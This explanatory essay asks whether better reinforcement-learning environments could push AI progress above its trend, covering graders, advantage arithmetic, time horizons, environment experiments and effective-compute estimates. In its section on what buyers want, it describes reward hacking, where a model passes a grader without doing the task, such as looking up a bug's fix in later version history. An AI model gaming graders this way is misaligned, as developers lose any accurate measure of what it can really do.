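# Will better reinforcement-learning environments speed up AI progress beyond its trend?

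## What is an RL environment, and what is the trend that better ones might beat?

A reinforcement-learning (RL) environment is a practice setting, such as a copy of a software project, a mock website or a spreadsheet program, in which an AI model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. AI companies use the scores to change the model so that it succeeds more often. Building environments has become a trade of its own. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in or close to this trade for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They cite a news report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in one year. One researcher told them that many of the environments in circulation are useless, often because they are hastily made, buggy copies of websites.

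Some people take that last point as good news. They reason that if models have improved this much with poor environments, progress will jump once good ones arrive. To judge whether they are right, we need some idea of what an environment does during training and how fast progress would be without better ones.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Companies train large language models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The corpus is made up of text that already exists. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, by Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, lists books, academic articles, blog posts and Reddit discussions as the usual sources, and argues that RL has no such ready-made supply.

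In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, something scores its attempts, and the training program changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The environment consists of the actions the model can take and whatever determines their effects, such as the files on a disk or the state of a simulated shop. A task is one goal set in that environment, with a prompt that describes the goal and a grader (a test, program or judging model) that scores the attempt. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

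People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Barber and Denain note that one spreadsheet environment may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one, and that some people in the industry use "environment" for the whole package, including the tasks.

### One coding task, step by step

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) describe training an openly available model on thousands of coding tasks and print an example task in full. It comes from DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user had removed a row from a ten-row dataset and reported that DeepChem still gave its size as ten.

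The environment for this task is a copy of the DeepChem repository from before the bug was fixed, on an isolated virtual machine with a command line and tools for searching and editing files. The prompt is the user's bug report. The grader is a short test that builds a ten-row dataset, removes a row and checks that the reported size is nine. The test fails on the old code. DeepChem's own developers fixed the bug by adding one line.

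A rollout starts with the bug report. The model writes a command, the environment runs it and returns the output, and the model writes its next command with access to the whole history. It might look for the faulty function, write a script that reproduces the error, edit a line, then run the script again. When the model issues the "submit" command, the rollout ends and the grader gives it 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. (Golubev and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for very long rollouts, which the arithmetic below leaves out.) Details of the environment matter. For example, the trainers in *What Broke & Why* (2026), who used similar tasks, cut the machine off from the internet so that the model could not fetch the answer.

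One rollout is not enough to learn from, so Golubev and colleagues had the model attempt each task ten times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose three of the ten pass. The average score is 0.3, and the training program works out an "advantage" for each rollout:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread, is 0.46 here. Each passing rollout therefore gets an advantage of about +1.53 and each failing one about −0.65. The program then adjusts the weights to make the text of the passing rollouts slightly more probable and the text of the failing ones slightly less so.

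This method gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the edit that fixed the bug. It compensates by training on many rollouts. Golubev and colleagues used 300 tasks and 3,000 rollouts per iteration in the first stage of training, and ran more than 100 iterations in total. Their model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, rose from 11% to 39%. The first nine points came from a preliminary round in which the model imitated its own successful attempts, and the rest came from RL.

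### When every attempt passes, or every attempt fails

If all ten rollouts pass, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change, even though the company has paid for the rollouts. The same happens if all ten fail.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put this into a formula for pass-or-fail scores. If *k* of *G* attempts succeed, the strength of the update is

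σ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) ÷ *G*

With eight attempts, σ is 0.5 when four succeed, 0.33 when only one does, and zero when none or all do. When every attempt has the same result, the group lacks either a success to imitate or a failure to avoid.

Unanimous groups are common. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. Bay and Yearick calculated that in a collection of 215,608 maths problems, 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The training method in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University among others, discards unanimous groups and draws more problems until the batch is full. Adding this step raised a model's score on a 2024 maths competition from 42% to 50%.

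A task is therefore useful only for a model at a certain level. For their second stage, Golubev and colleagues removed the tasks their model already solved two-thirds of the time and those it had never solved, which left 2,028 of the original 7,249. A collection of environments becomes less useful as the model improves, so a company that wants RL to continue working has to keep finding harder tasks. This makes some improvement in environments a normal part of the business.

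### Two measures of progress

The dispute over better environments is about the speed of AI progress, and people mostly measure that speed in one of two ways.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, which is 50% unless stated otherwise. METR uses a set of tasks, mostly in software. It times paid professionals on some of them and estimates how long the others would take. David Rein, a METR researcher, gave examples on the AXRP podcast (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*). Picking out the file that probably contains a password takes a few seconds, writing a short script to process a small table of data takes an experienced person a few minutes, and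 repairing a neural network after somebody has scrambled part of it takes around eight hours.

The model then tries the same tasks. It usually does well on the short ones and badly on the long ones, and METR fits a curve to the results (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

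The five hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long Opus 4.5 works unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The figure also doesn't apply to all five-hour jobs, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most office work. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

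The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. The index avoids this problem by linking benchmarks together, 41 by Epoch AI's count. A statistical procedure uses the results of models tested on several benchmarks to infer which benchmarks are harder, and a good result on a harder one raises a model's score more.

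Epoch AI set the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, at 150. These values are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In principle, a ten-point gain represents the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

### What "above trend" means

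"Above trend" has meaning only if the measure and the period are stated. The baseline trend is a line fitted to a measure's values over some past period and extended forward. For the time horizon, this line represents a constant doubling time, which is the time it takes for the horizon of the best models to double.

Whether progress looks faster or slower than the trend can depend on the years used to fit the trend. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 196.5 days for a line that starts in 2019 and 88.6 days for one that starts in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Starting from that score, the horizon should have reached about 157 minutes at the slower rate, or about 508 at the faster rate, by the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later. Opus 4.5 measured 320 minutes, which is well above the first figure and below the second. This calculation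 is only an illustration, because it starts from one model's score instead of from the fitted lines, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 includes 508 minutes, and METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026.

The word "jump" is also ambiguous. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 60 minutes, the horizon doubles every six months, and an improvement arrives in month 6. A jump could mean that the horizon doubles overnight and then continues to grow at the old rate. It could also mean that nothing changes overnight, but the horizon doubles every four months from then on.

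| Month | Baseline trend | Single step in month 6 | Faster rate from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 min | 240 min | 120 min |
| 12 | 240 min | 480 min | 339 min |
| 18 | 480 min | 960 min | 960 min |
| 24 | 960 min | 1,920 min | 2,715 min |
| 30 | 1,920 min | 3,840 min | 7,680 min |

For the first year after the event, the step looks more impressive than the faster rate. But the step only ever puts the world six months ahead of schedule, while the lead from the faster rate keeps growing. Here, "trend break" means a lasting change of rate, so a single step that puts models above the line without changing the rate doesn't count. With only a few months of data, the two are hard to tell apart, and either may look like an unusually good model.

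### The dispute, and what "priced in" means

Some people hope that AI capability will leap ahead of its trend once companies have good RL environments. On this view, companies have multiplied the computing power they use for RL, but have used much of it on bad environments because good ones were hard to get quickly. With good environments, the same computing power would teach models far more. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025). He agreed that companies would get better environments and that these would account for a substantial part of progress over the next year or two. But he denied that this would push progress above trend. He thought better environments had already driven a good deal of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the improvement was already "priced in".

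The phrase "priced in" comes from the stock market. If everyone expects a drug company to win approval for a new medicine next month, investors buy the shares now, so the price rises now and hardly moves on the day of the approval. The approval still matters a great deal, because the price would fall if the regulator refused it.

If AI companies kept getting better environments during the years a trend line covers, its slope already includes the effect, and extending the line assumes that similar improvements will continue. Progress would then need better environments, or something equally useful, just to stay on the line. To beat it, environments would have to improve faster than they did in those years, or each improvement would have to have a larger effect. How much of their effect the slope includes also depends on the period chosen. The current wave of RL on checkable tasks began with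 OpenAI's o1 in 2024, so a line that starts in 2019 covers mostly years in which such environments played little part, and its slope includes less of their effect than the slope of a line that starts in 2024.

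## What makes an environment better, and how much does a better one improve the model?

Whether better environments could speed up AI progress beyond its trend depends partly on how much more a model learns from a good environment than from a bad one. People who build and buy environments largely agree on what "good" means. There is less experimental evidence on how much a good environment improves a model, and most of the experiments use models far weaker than the best.

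### What buyers and builders look for

For an early 2026 article, Barber and Denain interviewed people at environment start-ups, the leading AI companies and newer, smaller labs. The quality these people mentioned most consistently was resistance to reward hacking. A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score without doing what the task's author intended. For example, if the environment for a bug-fixing task includes the project's later version history, the model could look up how the developers fixed the bug, and the grader would still pass the attempt.

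The training program can't distinguish an honest pass from a hack, so it reinforces both. This does the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a model attempts a task 64 times, fails honestly 63 times and fools the grader once. By the advantage formula in the previous section, the false success gets an advantage of about +7.9 and each honest failure about −0.13, so the program strongly reinforces the hack. On a task where half the attempts succeed honestly, a success gets only +1, and the program reinforces many honest successes along with a single hack.

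One founder told Barber and Denain that closing these loopholes takes many rounds of checking. The choice of grader matters too. Tests that run the model's code are hard to cheat, but they can't distinguish a well-designed solution from an ugly one that also passes. Models used as graders can assess design, but they have other weaknesses. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, Jiaxin Zhang's 2026 review of the field, describes graders in a coding project, R2E-Gym, that responded to the style of a model's reasoning instead of the quality of its code.

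Interviewees also wanted the current model to solve each task at least occasionally. Several gave a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The model learns nothing from a task it never solves, as discussed in the previous section, and such a task may be impossible, for example because the grader checks for something the prompt never mentions. A task is known to be possible if the model solves it once without cheating, or if a person solves it without seeing the answer.

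Learning from a task with a 2% pass rate still takes many rollouts, because even a group of 64 contains no success about a quarter of the time. Such a task can be worth including anyway, because the model improves during training and may later solve it half the time. One interviewee therefore suggested a mix, with some tasks at 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%. As the model learns from the easier tasks, it starts to solve the ones it never solved before, and the trainers can drop a task once its pass rate is around 70%.

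This progression works only if the tasks share skills. If nothing the model learns from the 30% tasks helps with the 0% tasks, those stay at 0%. One researcher therefore wanted tasks that resemble each other and draw on the same skills, which limits how varied a single collection should be.

The remaining criterion is fidelity to real software. *Echoverse*, a July 2026 Microsoft project by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, shows what goes wrong without it. On the project's mock lodging site, a faulty guest-count control stopped correct bookings from registering. Fixing it raised the share of affected bookings that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. In a mock chat program, the grader no longer matched the program's data, and only 34% of the tasks could be graded until the team realigned it.

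Besides wasting rollouts, faults like these can teach the model to avoid features that work in the real product. If a feature is broken in the copy, rollouts that use it fail, while rollouts that avoid it may pass.

### Why quality control is the bottleneck

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. The faults described above help explain why. A task with a loophole can't be told apart from a sound one by reading it, and an accountant who knows what a realistic accounting task looks like may not know how a model would cheat on it. To find and fix the loophole, someone has to run a model on the task many times, read the rollouts that passed, repair the grader and start again.

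In people who write tasks, interviewees valued knowledge of the subject and skill at prompting above training in machine learning. One thought that a heavy user of an AI coding tool might be a better judge than an AI researcher of what the best models can and can't do. Supervisors of task writers need this judgement too, and they have to keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't just having a language model write the tasks. A lab researcher said such supervisors are hard to find. Another founder said the company's revenue was limited by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality.

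Automatically generated tasks still need checking. Jiaxin Zhang describes Endless Terminals, a project that uses a program to generate command-line tasks. Its developers had a strong model attempt each task 16 times and discarded the tasks it never solved. This removed about half the tasks that had passed the earlier checks.

### One carefully built environment

Surge AI, which sells environments, has published an experiment with one of its own, a simulated customer-support desk at a fictional online shop for PC parts (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*). The environment has more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies, which the model works with through 23 tools. In one task, the model has to find the part in an order that is incompatible with the rest, recommend a replacement and work out the new price.

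Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each, and a judging model checks the final answer against the list. The training score is the share of criteria the answer meets, but an answer passes the evaluation only if it meets all of them.

The Surge team trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in a single pass, with 16 rollouts per task. On 150 other tasks from the same shop, the model's pass rate rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, a gain of about 17 tasks. This put it above Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%) and roughly level with GPT-5.1 (36.86%). The comparison favours GLM 4.6 because it had just been trained in the same shop with the same tools.

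The team also tested the model on outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple (single tool calls) | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel (several tool calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service in another shop) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting because many of the benchmark's tasks, such as managing servers or grading coursework, have little to do with PC parts. The model also became more reliable, solving 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10.

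But the experiment didn't compare Corecraft with a worse environment. It shows that training on Corecraft helped, but not that Corecraft's quality was the reason, since a cruder imitation might have helped as much. In *Corecraft*, a conference workshop abstract, Mehta (2026) attributed the gains on outside benchmarks to the environment's design. The full paper is more cautious and lists a test against degraded versions as future work. Surge also has a commercial interest in the answer.

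### Better environments against worse ones

In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) made the kind of comparison that Corecraft lacks. They turned programming puzzles into small environments where the model has to call tools to find the answer. In one, the model has to find the number in a hidden sorted list that is closest to a target, and it can ask for one element at a time.

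The team then dropped tasks that needed fewer than 10 or more than 256 tool calls, tasks with fewer than four different tools, and tasks that Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, solved more than once in four attempts. They trained one copy of that model on the unfiltered collection and another on the filtered one, with the same settings.

| Qwen2.5-32B | Unseen CodeGym environments | Average of six outside benchmarks |
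|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| Unfiltered tasks | 75.0% | 46.2% |
| Filtered tasks | 81.0% | 49.6% |

Filtering nearly doubled the gain on outside benchmarks, from 3.9 points to 7.3. This is fairly direct evidence that a model learns more from the same training when the tasks are better. But Du and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds only for models smaller than this one, so some of the difference may be chance. The filter selected for difficulty and complexity, and an earlier step had already removed environments that crashed or had no solution, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from broken environments, such as buggy copies of websites.

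Pandya and colleagues came closer to measuring that harm when they compared "deep" and "shallow" copies of applications. They define a deep environment as one that supports every step its tasks require and leaves a result in the database that a grader can check, though it need not reproduce every feature of the original product. A shallow environment offers short, self-contained tasks in which early choices have no later consequences.

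Training on rollouts from deep environments raised a model's success rate on two real websites, while training on rollouts from shallow ones did not. On Allrecipes, the success rate was 80% before training, 75% after training on shallow environments and 85% after training on deep ones. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the rates were 48%, 48% and 65%.

The Allrecipes result is weak evidence that a shallow environment is worse than none, because with a few dozen tasks per site, five points is about two tasks. The 17-point gain on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss. Microsoft's *Echoverse* announcement presents depth as the only difference between the two models, but in the full report, Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of training rollouts, though similar in size, were not matched.

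After two rounds of fixes to the mock lodging site, a model trained on it scored 38.5%, compared with 16.2% for a model trained on the original version. But the team tested each model in its own version of the site, and the repairs made new tasks possible, so the test changed along with the training.

### Twelve simulated applications

In its main experiment, Echoverse trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on all twelve of its environments. Ten imitate types of application, including email, banking, health records and code hosting. The other two each give practice with one awkward control, the date picker or the nested search filter, in many designs. Graders check the outcome against the application's database, so a model fails if it only claims to have made a booking. Training raised the model's average score on tests in these environments from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7%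 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4.

The rise from 36.5% to 67.1%, however, came from imitation rather than RL. GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, the graders picked out its successful rollouts, and the small model learned to imitate 21,009 of them. The environments supplied the tasks and filtered out the failures, but much of the skill came from GPT-5.4, and a company that already has the best model has no stronger one to imitate.

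Du and colleagues' results suggest that imitation can come close to RL. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.9% on the outside benchmarks after imitating 10,000 successful rollouts by a stronger model, compared with 49.6% through RL.

Pandya and colleagues then ran RL on the model that had learned by imitation, using 353 tasks from five of the applications that it solved some of the time. Its score on 125 other tasks from the same applications rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. This result is more relevant to companies at the frontier because the model improved beyond what it had learned from its teacher. But it comes from a single run on a small test. If each task is graded pass or fail, the sampling error is about four points on each score. The report gives no results for this model outside the five applications.

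### More environments, or more practice in the same ones?

A company can spend money on improving its existing environments, adding tasks to them or buying new ones. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that new environments provide something that improving old ones or adding tasks to them can't. They define an environment by its rules: which actions are available, how the world responds to them, what the model observes and what feedback it gets. Adding a thousand products to a mock shop therefore allows new tasks but doesn't create a new environment, while changing the shop's tools or requiring a manager's approval for refunds does. Two environments count as different only if a model could detect the difference by acting in them.

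The position paper argues that adding tasks to one environment improves average performance in that environment, whereas a general agent needs good average performance across many. Performance can improve in one environment without improving across others, because a strategy that suits one set of rules may fail under another. The paper includes no experiment. It accepts that extra tasks may be enough where the software stays the same, and that careful work by human experts is often the fastest way to a good environment.

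*RLVE* (2025) trained each of four models on smaller and larger collections of environments, kept everything else the same, and tested the models on 50 environments that were in none of the collections. All four did better after training on more environments. Each environment can generate an unlimited number of problems, so the gain must have come from variety rather than from a larger supply of problems. The test environments were of the same general type as the training ones, though, so the result is only weak evidence about office work or large software projects.

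Pandya and colleagues found something similar with imitation learning. They increased the number of training rollouts from 6,400 to 20,000 without adding environments. Scores in the training environments kept rising, but the success rate on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites, rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%. On Online-Mind2Web, a second live-web benchmark, it fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. When they added environments instead, the WebVoyager score kept rising and was highest with all twelve.

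*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems in four environments did better on outside maths tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The training sets differed in both the source of the problems and the number of environments, so either difference could explain the result.

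Variety seems to have diminishing returns. Jiaxin Zhang reports that in the Agent-World project, the average score over four domains roughly doubled as the number of environments went from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off. A second project, AgentWorldModel, found the same pattern. If this holds for larger models, a company that already trains on hundreds of varied environments will gain much less from another hundred than a newcomer would from its first hundred, unless the added environments cover something new.

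### How far the gains carry over

In every experiment that tested both, the model improved more on tests that resembled its training than on other tests.

| Training | Gain on tests like the training tasks | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, RL (Mehta and colleagues) | 11.4 points | 2.0 to 7.4 points on four benchmarks |
| Filtered CodeGym, RL (Du and colleagues) | 50.9 points | 7.3 points on average over six benchmarks |
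| Echoverse, imitation (Pandya and colleagues) | 30.6 points | 2.9 to 7.7 points on two live-web benchmarks |

Points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, so the exact ratios mean little. Which outside scores moved is more informative. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 14 points on a simulation of household chores and 13 on a retail customer-service benchmark. Both require a model to take many steps and react to the results, which it had practised in training. It gained only 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The team also trained QwQ-32B, which is more like today's best models in that it already reasoned at length before answering. Its scores rose by 2.4 points on average, but fell by 3.3 on logic puzzles and did not change on MMLU-Pro.

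Endless Terminals is a clearer case of weak transfer. According to Jiaxin Zhang, models improved a lot on the project's own generated tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 nominally tests the same kind of work, using command-line tasks that people wrote and selected, but the models' scores on it stayed low unless they had first learned from example solutions.

Researchers don't yet know which environments transfer best. *Corecraft* attributes transfer to realism. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), an overview of RL environments, warns that training only on very hard problems can make a model worse at simpler, related ones. It also reports strong transfer among maths, code and science, which appear often in pretraining text, and very little from abstract logic. But in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), models trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, did well even in a simulated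 science laboratory. In that study, transfer correlated with how much information an environment displays and how much planning it demands. The study covers few environments and describes its evidence as only indicative.

### What this says about the best models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 72 billion parameters that started from low scores, which left room for gains that a stronger model has already made. For example, after practice on date pickers and search filters, Pandya and colleagues' small model went from 34% to 57% on unfamiliar date pickers. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the same test, so the same practice would add very little to it.

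Du and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more, and their results support this up to 32 billion parameters. The average outside gain was 2.8 points at 7 billion parameters, 4.6 at 14 billion and 7.3 at 32 billion, but it fell to 4.1 at 72 billion. That drop is hard to interpret, because they trained the largest model for only half as many steps once its training score had stopped rising. Four models from one family are also a weak basis for predicting the gain for a far larger model.

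Corecraft is the best evidence that the leading models of early 2026 could still improve by training in environments. The highest score on a later, expanded set of its tasks was Claude Opus 4.6's 30.8%. Some of the failures were elementary. For example, when asked for all of a product's November orders, GPT-5.2 ran a search that could return at most ten results. It got ten, none from before 18 November, and treated the list as complete. Training with a grader that penalises this mistake might well fix it, and checking for missing results is useful in many jobs.

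None of these experiments, however, tested better environments on a frontier model that had already trained on many decent ones. The effect on such a model is what matters for the trend, and it could be much smaller than the effect on a model new to this kind of training.

The effect on overall progress also depends on which skills improve. A model that only gets better at customer support will hardly raise its score on a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas better planning and checking of its own work should improve its results on many benchmarks at once. The experiments show some signs of these broader gains, such as the Toolathlon result, but they are small compared with the narrow ones.

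Narrow gains could still add up if a company bought environments for enough different kinds of work. In a small example, Pandya and colleagues added their mock code-hosting site to an earlier training mix, and the model's score on the real GitHub rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, while its score across all the WebVoyager sites rose from 50.9% to 52.9%. Progress of this kind would look faster on benchmarks that resemble the environments than in jobs that no environment covered.

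## How fast are compute and environments growing, and how much progress does that growth imply?

Most of these experiments report gains in benchmark points, which don't show how far ahead of the trend better environments would put a company. So forecasters often convert different kinds of improvement into one unit, the amount of computing power that would have had the same effect.

### Effective compute

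Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which people count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Suppose a better method lets a company reach with 10²⁵ FLOP a level of capability that used to take 4 × 10²⁵. The method has made the company's compute worth four times as much. Anson Ho calls this factor the compute efficiency gain in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article, and gives the usual definition:

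effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain

Greenblatt estimated how fast this product grows in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), four months before his post on environments. He expected spending on training compute to grow about 2.6x a year and the computation each dollar buys to grow about 1.35x, for a combined 3.5x. For methods, he started from an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy had fallen about threefold a year. But RL or a better mix of data can make a model much better at software work without improving its text prediction, so he guessed 4.5x for the tasks people care about. He said he had judged this by eye and that the true figure could be much higher.

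3.5 × 4.5 ≈ 16

To convert growth in effective compute into a speed of progress, we have to assume that each multiplication by the same factor adds the same amount of capability. Ho considers this a fair simplification for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or the logarithm of the time horizon, but not for the score on a single benchmark. If effective compute normally grows 16-fold in a year, a fourfold gain equals half a year of normal progress, because 4 × 4 = 16, and a twofold gain equals three months. For progress to be 50% faster, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 16^1.5 = 64 in a year, which is four times the normal factor.

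By this rough estimate, if better environments made training four times as effective, on top of everything the companies would have done anyway, the best models would gain a one-time lead of six months over the trend. To keep progress 50% faster for three years, the companies would need another fourfold gain every year, or a factor of 64 in total.

The same conversion works for ECI points. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If a factor of 16 produces 14 points, a factor of four produces seven, and a year at the faster pace would produce 21.

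### How fast compute is growing

Greenblatt's 3.5x is lower than the growth Epoch AI has measured in training compute for leading language models, which has been about 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x). Much of the difference comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs have become 1.4 times as long each year. Without that increase, compute would have grown about 3.6x a year (5 divided by 1.4). It also estimates that companies will reach the longest worthwhile duration, about nine months, around 2027. Greenblatt left out longer runs on purpose. The faster methods improve, the more a company loses by committing to a long run that can't use the latest ones.

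Recent growth also differs from the average since 2020. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. An analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Compute for RL, in contrast, grew quickly. Redwood Research cites OpenAI's statement that it used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. Greenblatt guessed that o3's RL run used about as much computing time as all of GPT-4's pretraining.

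Other companies had moved much less of their compute to RL. Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that Google's post-training of Gemini 2.5 Pro (the stages after pretraining, including RL) took less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining. A company can therefore increase its RL compute several times over while its total training compute barely changes, so the total is a poor guide to how many environments the company needs.

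### How fast methods are improving

Estimates of progress from better methods vary far more than estimates of compute growth. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates, of roughly 3x to 4x a year, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a study of falling prices. Epoch AI's more recent research, from 2025, has a main estimate of 6x. Ho's own best guess for all stages of training is 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, though he said he might give a different answer on another day.

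The highest widely discussed figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It takes a level of capability, such as a score of 30 on a combined benchmark index, and lists the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. It then fits a line through those models to measure how fast the compute needed for that score has fallen. Across different scores, the median was 16x a year and the weighted average was about 60x.

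The results for individual scores ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, which suggests that a few unusual models can change them greatly. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible. When the researcher removed both, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The reader accepted that the original objection was wrong but still thought the method was unreliable.

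A more basic problem is that this method measures how quickly other models catch up with an existing capability. Catching up takes fewer resources than getting there first, partly because a follower can imitate a stronger model, so MIRI's figure is probably too high for progress at the frontier.

The amount of progress that better environments have to achieve depends on which estimate is used. The table first combines Greenblatt's two figures. It then combines Epoch AI's 5x for compute with Ho's best guess for methods and with each end of his interval.

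| Estimate | Compute | Methods | Effective compute per year | Value of a 4x gain | Extra factor for a year 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 3.5x | 4.5x | 16x | 6.0 months | 4.0x |
| Epoch AI, 2026, low | 5x | 2x | 10x | 7.2 months | 3.2x |
| Epoch AI, 2026, central | 5x | 10x | 50x | 4.3 months | 7.1x |
| Epoch AI, 2026, high | 5x | 50x | 250x | 3.0 months | 15.8x |

The measured capability trend is the same in every row. If effective compute grew by a larger factor per year to produce that trend, each fourfold increase produced less progress, and better environments would have to raise effective compute by more to break the trend. Greenblatt's extra factor of four is therefore near the lower end of the range.

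The multiplication is also less reliable than it looks. Ho pointed out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so 10x a year implies that methods became about a million times more efficient, yet the two models don't look that different in design. Some methods may help more at larger scale, which could explain the discrepancy. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the innovations they tested explained less than a factor of ten, and others from the literature explained less than another factor of ten.

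Larger runs seem to explain much of the rest. In the experiments for MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A summary of the research suggests that what looks like algorithmic progress may largely result from growing compute. If so, a slowdown in compute would also slow the apparent progress in methods. Ho gives this explanation some weight, but warns that the study extrapolates from tiny models across five orders of magnitude.

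### How much of the progress in methods is really data?

The other explanation is better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued that forecasters should treat compute, algorithms and data as three separate inputs. People usually label any progress that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress", which suggests it came from clever changes to the training program. Millidge thought few such changes since 2022 had mattered much. He wrote that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but is vastly better, mostly because its developers trained it on more data and on data much closer to the tasks people test.

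He based this on experience and called his evidence "theoretically just vibes". He proposed checking it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, did something close to this. The experimenters took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, newer data improved compute efficiency by 12.0x over the period, and newer recipes improved it by 3.7x.

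The newest recipe with the newest data gained 1.57x a year over the oldest recipe with the oldest data, or about 15x in six years. Multiplying the separate gains from data and recipes would give 44x. The two gains therefore overlapped when converted into compute, which is another reason to be careful about multiplying separate estimates.

The experiment supports Millidge's view for small pretraining runs but provides little evidence about RL. Its write-up gives two reasons why the result may not hold for the largest models. First, large models can absorb much more useless text than small ones. Second, many improvements in model design were valuable because they kept very large runs from failing, a benefit that a test on small runs can't detect.

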